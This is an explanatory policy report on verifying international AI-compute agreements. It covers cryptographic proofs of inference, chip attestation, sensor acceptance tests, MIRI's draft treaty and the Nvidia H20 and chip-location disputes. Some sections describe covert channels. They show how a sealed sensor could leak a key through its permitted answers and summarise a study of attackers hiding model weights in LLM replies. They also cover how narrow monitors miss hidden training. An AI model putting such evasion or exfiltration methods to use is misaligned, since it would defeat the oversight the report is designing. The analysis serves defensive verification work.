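The preloaded neutron detectors compared two warheads without creating a picture of either. Cryptographers can do something similar for a computation, without a detector. The operator publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that ties the operator to one set of weights. When the model produces an answer, the operator's computer also produces a proof that the answer came from those weights and the given input. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning the weights.

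The operator has to trust the mathematics and its own software, but no foreign equipment enters the site. The weak point is the proof's scope, since a valid proof concerns one precisely specified computation, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). It could establish that the declared model gave an answer, but not what the chips did for the rest of the day.

Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but making one takes far longer. *DiFR* collects figures for earlier systems, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for one of them, zkLLM, on a smaller model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for a newer system aimed at training. These comparisons are rough because the conditions differed.

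| What the proof covered | Model size (weights) | Time to make it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, using a general-purpose system | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| One run of the model, using zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| One run of the model, using zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| A forward pass over 512 tokens | Just over 1 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
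| A forward pass over 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

With models of these sizes, a chip normally produces a token in a small fraction of a second. *DiFR* estimates that, at zkLLM's rate for a 13-billion-parameter model, a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs. Proving everything is infeasible, but 100 spot checks a day, at 131 seconds each, would take under four hours.

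The time a check would take is less certain for larger models. In the *zkLLMPoT* tests, the time grew 8.3-fold while the number of weights grew 104-fold. If that trend continued to a trillion weights, a check would take about a quarter of an hour. If the time instead grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would take nearly three hours. These timings also cover only the forward pass, and training has two further stages. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a model so that many machines can work at once, but the proof sizes it reports are for small models.

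A proof that takes less computation but lacks the zero-knowledge property can reveal a model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the operator commit to every intermediate value in a run, then reveal only a random path through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But the revealed path includes some of the model's weights, which make up about half of a 3.4-megabyte proof. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each is 14 gigabytes, so a little over 8,000 proofs could reveal the whole model if the paths never overlapped. An operator could safely use this method only inside a sealed facility, or a very limited number of times.

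### Signed reports from the chip

Chipmakers already sell secure hardware that can report which program it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of Nvidia chips. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party checks the signature and whether the measurement matches the program it expects. The GPU releases the keys that let the work begin only after these checks pass. Encryption protects the data in memory and on the links between the processor and the GPUs, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it.

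An inspection program could run in this way on the operator's own chips. Both sides would read its code beforehand, and the inspectors would receive its answer with a signature showing that nobody had swapped the program. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this method to safety tests, so the auditor does not see the model and the developer does not see the test questions. The method still requires trusting the hardware maker. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would often have to rely on an American company's signature.

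Of the methods that handle full data, this one slows computation the least and is the furthest developed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Several companies already sell inference on such hardware. The main shortcoming has been scale. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the technology as limited to single GPUs. The Blackwell paper, published in August, describes encrypted links among several GPUs in one system, which is still well short of a training run on thousands of chips.

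A signature also covers only the program that ran under protection. Inspectors could confirm that a chip did nothing else only if the secure mode were permanent or they had other evidence of what the chip did outside it. The hardware may also be breakable, and a flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired. Baker and colleagues note that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

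### Review on site and erasure

The last method relies more on people than on computers. The sensor writes its readings to storage with no outside connection. Inspectors visit and review the log with the operator's staff. Together they delete whatever exceeds the agreed limit, and the inspectors leave with a short signed report. Baker and colleagues point out that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already read device logs on site under the host's supervision.

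Reviewing the log works only if it is small. One reading a second makes 173 kilobytes a day, which two technicians could examine in an afternoon. A probe like Kimpson's produces about 35 gigabytes a day from one chip, too much for anyone to search for a stray secret. A program would have to reduce the data first, and the operator would then have to trust that program.

As at Votkinsk, watching data being erased does not prove that no copy exists. If the sensor encrypts its log with a key split between the two sides, the operator can make every copy unreadable by destroying its half. This fails only if someone copied the readings or the whole key while the log was open for review. The method needs little new technology, but it requires visits and trained staff, and an inspector who comes once a month may learn of a violation a month late.

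### How the methods compare with the limits of 1989

The Memorandum of Agreement limited what an instrument measured, what the inspectors kept and who could see it. Each of the AI methods relies mainly on one or two of these limits.

| Method | What it mainly limits | Closest rule in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or coarser meter | What the instrument measures | The two strips at Votkinsk, the 10-millimetre limit at Magna |
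| Sealed device | What the inspectors see | None, since inspectors saw every permitted picture |
| Hashes and recomputed samples | What the inspectors keep and see | Original images stored at the portal, with signed copies |
| Zero-knowledge proof | What the inspectors see | None |
| Signed reports from the chip | What the inspectors see | The equipment list, and the rule on what a device "can perform" |
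| Joint review and erasure | What the inspectors keep | Erasing a scan that ran over, while the Soviet side watched |

Hashes improve on the 1989 arrangement because the operator stores the originals, whereas the CargoScan images were kept in an American building. Slower meters and zero-knowledge proofs would leave the inspecting Party with no store of secrets to exploit if relations broke down and it stopped honouring the rules. With a sealed device, by contrast, the secret has been inside a machine that the other side helped to design.

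### Hidden messages in a permitted answer

The builder of a sealed device might use its permitted answers as a code to send out secret information. Suppose the device reports every hour and the parties accept an "inconclusive" result 5 percent of the time. A dishonest builder could encode a message in which hours are inconclusive. By the standard entropy formula, each report could then carry up to about 0.29 bits, or about 7 bits a day. At that rate, the device could send out a 256-bit key in just over five weeks.

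An AI sensor could be limited to the agreed information by making its reports fully predictable. If the operator runs the same agreed program on the same data, the operator can predict each answer and question any that differs. Reporting once a day at a fixed time, instead of hourly, would cut the capacity for hidden messages by a factor of 24 and prevent the device from signaling through its timing.

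Ordinary AI services have a similar problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the model's weights in its replies to users. Recomputing the replies shows how far they depart from what the model should have produced, which sets an upper bound on how much the attacker could have hidden. The bound is above zero, so a slow leak remains possible. Such a leak may be too slow to be useful for stealing weights, but it could still reveal something as small as a cryptographic key.

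### Narrow sensors are easier to fool

Each reading the parties give up is one less thing a cheat has to imitate. The two X-ray strips might have missed a sleeve on an SS-20's second stage, and a meter that records only one quantity might miss a run that leaves that quantity unchanged.

A narrow sensor can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of Kimpson's tests, the program learned what declared work looked like from recordings of only a model generating answers, but the separate recordings used to set the alarm level also included an idle chip. Idle current looked so unfamiliar that the alarm level rose above the scores of real training. The program then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms on declared work. Testing the program on known training would have exposed the fault, since it flagged only 0.17 percent of that training instead of all of it. But such a test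 did not expose training hidden in the reference recording.

Better testing is therefore only part of the answer. Inspectors could also combine a narrow sensor that runs all the time with a few deep checks that the operator cannot predict, as the Americans combined the scanner with their eight openings a year. If inspectors picked five random days a year and had the protected facility recompute all of the site's work from those days, they would have about a 76 percent chance of checking at least one day of a secret 90-day run. The operator must hand over the hashes for every day before it learns which days were picked, or it could rewrite the records. The deep checks put more of the operator's secrets at risk, but only on five days and in one room.

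### Many small answers

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that a series of narrow reports can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when an analyst combines them with satellite images and information on hiring and publications. The article proposes a standard it calls filterability, under which the inspected party should be able to verify what the other side collected, retained and disclosed.

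What a sensor reveals depends largely on what it is designed to report. If it reports every day whether a large training run is under way, a year of reports shows when the laboratory's projects ran. If it reports whether the chips' work matches a confidential declaration that only the device can read, the answer is yes whenever the operator complies, so a year of reports reveals only that compliance. The blank field in the warhead comparison works the same way, because every detector behind a genuine weapon shows the same total.

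The second question is much harder to answer, because the device has to store the declaration and check it against detailed evidence. Some information would still leak, since false alarms would tend to occur when the operator tried something new. Where only the simpler question is practical, the parties could ask it less often. A monthly answer hides the exact day a run began, but a forbidden run could then go unreported for up to a month.

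## What must the parties settle before an AI sensor is switched on?

A sensor can cause a crisis the first day its owner uses it, even if it releases only the agreed information. CargoScan did so in March 1990 because the Memorandum of Agreement described the machine in detail but gave no one the job of deciding whether it was ready. An AI agreement would have to assign that job for thousands of devices. It would also need rules for software that changes after both sides have approved it, a problem the 1989 negotiators hardly had to consider.

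MIRI's draft agreement covers these questions in more detail than most proposals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the old American reporting threshold. A Coalition Technical Body would run the checks under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. MIRI leaves many details to unwritten annexes.

| Question | CargoScan rules, 1989 | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
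|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the equipment? | Both governments, in an annex | The Technical Body, subject to a veto by either council member |
| Who accepts an installed device? | Not settled | Not settled |
| What may the host examine? | Deliveries, manuals and daily operation | Not settled |
| Who approves changes? | Both governments | The Technical Body, subject to the same veto |
| What happens while a device is broken? | The missile can leave after four hours | The chips stay off |
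| Who decides disputes? | Both governments together | The council, by consensus |

### Passing the test

The veto in MIRI's draft settles who approves a method, such as metering a building's power, but not whether a particular meter in a particular building works. The draft sets no limit on misses or false alarms and doesn't specify who signs for an installed device. The veto also protects only two hosts, so a third country with a large data centre would have to accept whatever the Technical Body chose.

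The parties could agree on a numerical acceptance test. Suppose they will tolerate one false alarm a day across a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor. By a standard statistical rule, to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is within the limit, engineers need about three times the allowed interval between false alarms to pass without one. Here, that means running all the sensors for three days of declared work. To test detection, the inspecting Party could stage hidden training runs. If the sensors caught 59 out of 59, both sides could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of runs like those.

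A good sensor can fail such a three-day test. Even if its true false-alarm rate were a tenth of the limit, it would have about a one in four chance of raising at least one false alarm. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand how many retests to allow. The test also covers only the disguises tried, and a host that planned to cheat would leave out its best one, so the inspecting Party would have to bring disguises of its own.

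The parties must also settle who announces the test result. The 1990 dispute showed the risk of leaving that to either side, so acceptance should depend on the test itself. A device that passed would count as accepted after a fixed number of days unless the host named an agreed test item that the device had failed.

### What the host may examine

MIRI's draft gives the host no right to open a sensor or read its program, though its commentary asks for methods that are secure and narrowly scoped. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, the draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The most secretive hosts would then depend most on devices they had no agreed right to check. Baker and colleagues' proposal to let the operator take apart a random sample of the devices would suit those sites best. The Soviet side had a similar right over the American neutron detectors.

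The host also needs to know who will receive the readings. Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China, so both get everything it receives, including monitoring data. This is meant to let each government reach its own conclusions, since neither would rely on an international office alone. But if a sensor sent the Technical Body more information than it needed, the excess would also reach the host's main rival. On surprise visits to suspected sites, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Permanent sensors would need a limit at least as strict, preferably built into the device.

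### Changing the software

New software can change what a sensor does, so the host's approval of the first version is worth little unless it also covers later ones. As mentioned earlier, Petrie and Aarne proposed that a change take effect only after a set number of named parties had approved it. This works for planned improvements but is awkward in an emergency. If someone discovers a flaw that lets hackers into the sensor, waiting for approval leaves the operator's secrets exposed, while rushing to install a patch gives a dishonest inspector a chance to add something else. The parties could instead let the host switch the sensor off until both sides have read the patch, provided they have agreed what happens to the chips in the meantime.

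Refusing all updates would not work for long. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only about 4 × 10²² in three years, and a sensor tuned to the larger run might miss the smaller one. MIRI's draft restricts research to slow this trend, but its designers expect some progress to continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. A sensor could therefore pass its acceptance test one year and fail the next without any change to its software, which is a reason to repeat the test on a fixed schedule.

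Under MIRI's draft, the head of the Technical Body can respond to an emergency by immediately lowering the limit on training, changing the size of the chip clusters that count, or widening the restrictions on research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The emergency power does not cover the methods for checking how chips are used, so the limit could drop while the sensors were still set for the old one.

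### While the sensor is off

MIRI's draft reverses the default in CargoScan's four-hour rule. If the Technical Body judges that the available methods can't give enough assurance, the chips are turned off, and inspectors or other approved means confirm that they stay off.

The default is strict because large sites can compute so quickly. According to MIRI, 16 Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, and 100,000 would take less than three. A four-hour outage at the largest sites would therefore allow a complete forbidden run. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 chips would need about four months, and a day without the sensor would matter much less. The permitted outage should depend on the size of the site and the limit being checked.

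But the strict default is expensive for the host. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 cost about $310 million. Over a four-year working life, that comes to more than $200,000 for each day the chips sit idle, before any lost business. The plant's fines in 1990 were much smaller. An inspecting Party could therefore do its rival significant financial damage just by questioning a sensor.

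The vetoes weaken the rule. Each council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, apparently including a judgement that current methods are inadequate. Read literally, the draft lets the United States or China block an order to switch off its own chips, a protection other countries don't have.

A milder fallback than a shutdown may be possible. The draft lets the Technical Body cap the speed of the connections between chips, which with the training methods of 2025 would still allow inference. If a sensor failed, the site could switch to slow connections until it was repaired. The operator would lose only some of its business, and the inspecting Party would have less to fear from a long repair. The parties would have to install and test the cap before they needed it.

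### Who decides a dispute

MIRI's draft requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaining government can go to the council, which can ask the Technical Body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. This procedure would have suited the Soviet objections of February 1990.

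The council, however, acts by consensus. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about a sensor, they would judge their own dispute, as the parties did in the Special Verification Commission. The stakes would also be higher, because the draft allows a government with credible evidence of a forbidden project to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. If a sensor stopped sending data and the two sides could not agree whether it was broken or had been blocked, one of them might treat the missing data as evidence.

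It would help to have a small panel, chaired by someone from a third country, decide only whether a device had passed its agreed test. The governments would still decide the political question of whether anyone had broken the agreement. Neither would give up much, because both would already have accepted the test.

### The summons over the H20

China and the United States have already had a dispute over what an AI chip might secretly do, with no agreed test, panel or procedure for settling it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sold to Chinese customers. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (Tang, 2025). The Trump administration had lifted its ban on H20 sales to China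 about two weeks before.

Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked the company for an explanation and "relevant proof materials". The regulator's own public evidence was indirect and included no test results from an H20. It noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), it also cited unnamed American AI experts as revealing that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies".

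Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". This clearly denied a shutdown function but was less clear about location, since a chip could reveal its location without letting anyone control it.

Either side could have offered better evidence. China had the chips, so its engineers could have run some on an isolated network, recorded everything they sent, and looked for messages no user had requested. A single unexplained message, or a command that stopped a chip, would have been strong proof if others could reproduce it. Finding nothing would have proved much less, because a hidden function can stay inactive until it receives a signal the testers don't know.

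Nvidia could have let Chinese specialists read the chip's built-in software and confirm that chips in use were running the same software. That would have left the circuits and any later update unchecked, and it would have shown the company's trade secrets to the government of a country with competing chipmakers. Nvidia's denial revealed no secrets, but Beijing had no way to test it.

The two sides also applied different standards. Nvidia described what its chips did, while the Chinese complaint was partly about what they could be made to do, which was the standard for INF equipment. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. This did not contradict Nvidia's denial, because customers would choose whether to install the software. It was meant first for the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia was considering it for older generations, including the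 H20's, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Software experts quoted in the report thought Nvidia could add location checks without weakening the chips' security. A strict reader of the "can perform" rule might still have rejected the H20.

### How a chip proves where it is

American officials wanted location checks on chips because of smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months despite export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. In July, a White House plan called for the government to explore location checks.

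The method Transformer describes uses servers at known locations. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip could not appear nearer than it was unless somebody had extracted its secret key and put a copy in Malaysia.

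This is a good example of a narrow sensor. The timing reveals the chip's identity and rough distance but nothing about its workload. Nvidia's version is part of a larger product, now named Fleet Intelligence, which also uses the chips' internal readings to monitor their health and performance. Rahman and Tajdari could often recognise training from readings of this general kind, so a foreign customer could reasonably ask which readings leave the site.

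The semiconductor industry association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling it new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. They had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Washington and Beijing were both relying on a company's statements about its own chips, when a demonstration would have been more useful.

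Pressure grew in November 2026 because of a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over alleged smuggling to China. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign AI cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that fails to comply.

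Three days later the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but in early December it had not yet voted on the final version.

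The act would not let anyone switch off a chip, but Foster plans to propose another law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting. MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method and mentions "mutual killswitches" as an option for discouraging withdrawal. These proposals make the Chinese concern about future chips more reasonable than Nvidia's denial suggested, though they don't show that the H20 contained a remote shutdown function in 2025. Any agreement that put sensors on American chips in China would have to address that concern.

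### What was in place by December 2026

The monitoring arrangements of late 2026 rely mostly on people rather than instruments. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, some laboratories have pledged to host evaluators, and the European Commission has the power to evaluate models.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference does no harm here, but a treaty that limited "training" would need the same definition in both languages.

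In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports no plan for inspections or sensors in his remarks. Fleet Intelligence is closer to a sensor check, but a company imposes it on its customers to benefit one government, and nobody negotiated it with China.

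MIRI outlines stages leading from such beginnings to its full agreement. The first two consist of declarations, research on verification, secure communication channels, confidential reports and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries start testing ways to check what chips are doing only in the third stage. The incident channel belongs to the second, so in late 2026 they are still well short of switching on a treaty sensor.

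### Start with crude checks, or wait for good ones?

The case for starting early is that governments learn how to inspect through practice. MIRI notes that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that a staged path allows some action before there is support for a full agreement. Its draft cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned the nuclear tests the parties could check and left a ban on underground tests for later because they were hard to detect. A building meter or a location check could support a similarly modest AI rule, and the two sides could practise acceptance tests and repairs while the stakes were low.

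The opposing argument is that a weak check can be worse than none, because governments may relax after a clean result that means little. MIRI makes this argument too. It doubts that voluntary chip registration could reassure either power, since each would assume the other was hiding some, and it warns that a gradual start gives states more time to build secret sites. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises a related objection to the bill's March 2026 text, which would accept "periodic" audits as one of several options. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back in time. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her point about predictable visits doesn't depend on it. The INF inspectors' choice of which canister to open relied on the same idea.

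How much false assurance a weak check gives depends on how governments use it. Suppose one government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that another is cheating. If a check that would catch half of all cheats finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 5 percent. If the check would catch only one cheat in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent. Neither result is misleading if officials know the detection rate. The danger is that officials who don't know it will cut back on intelligence work or accept a stricter treaty because the check found nothing.

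This favours starting with crude checks, provided the parties publish the detection rate from the acceptance test with every result and limit the rule to what the check can detect. Location timing fits a rule about where chips may go, and a building meter fits a rule about very large training runs. Neither would verify a promise that a site was doing no dangerous research. MIRI proposes to check that through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside organisations.
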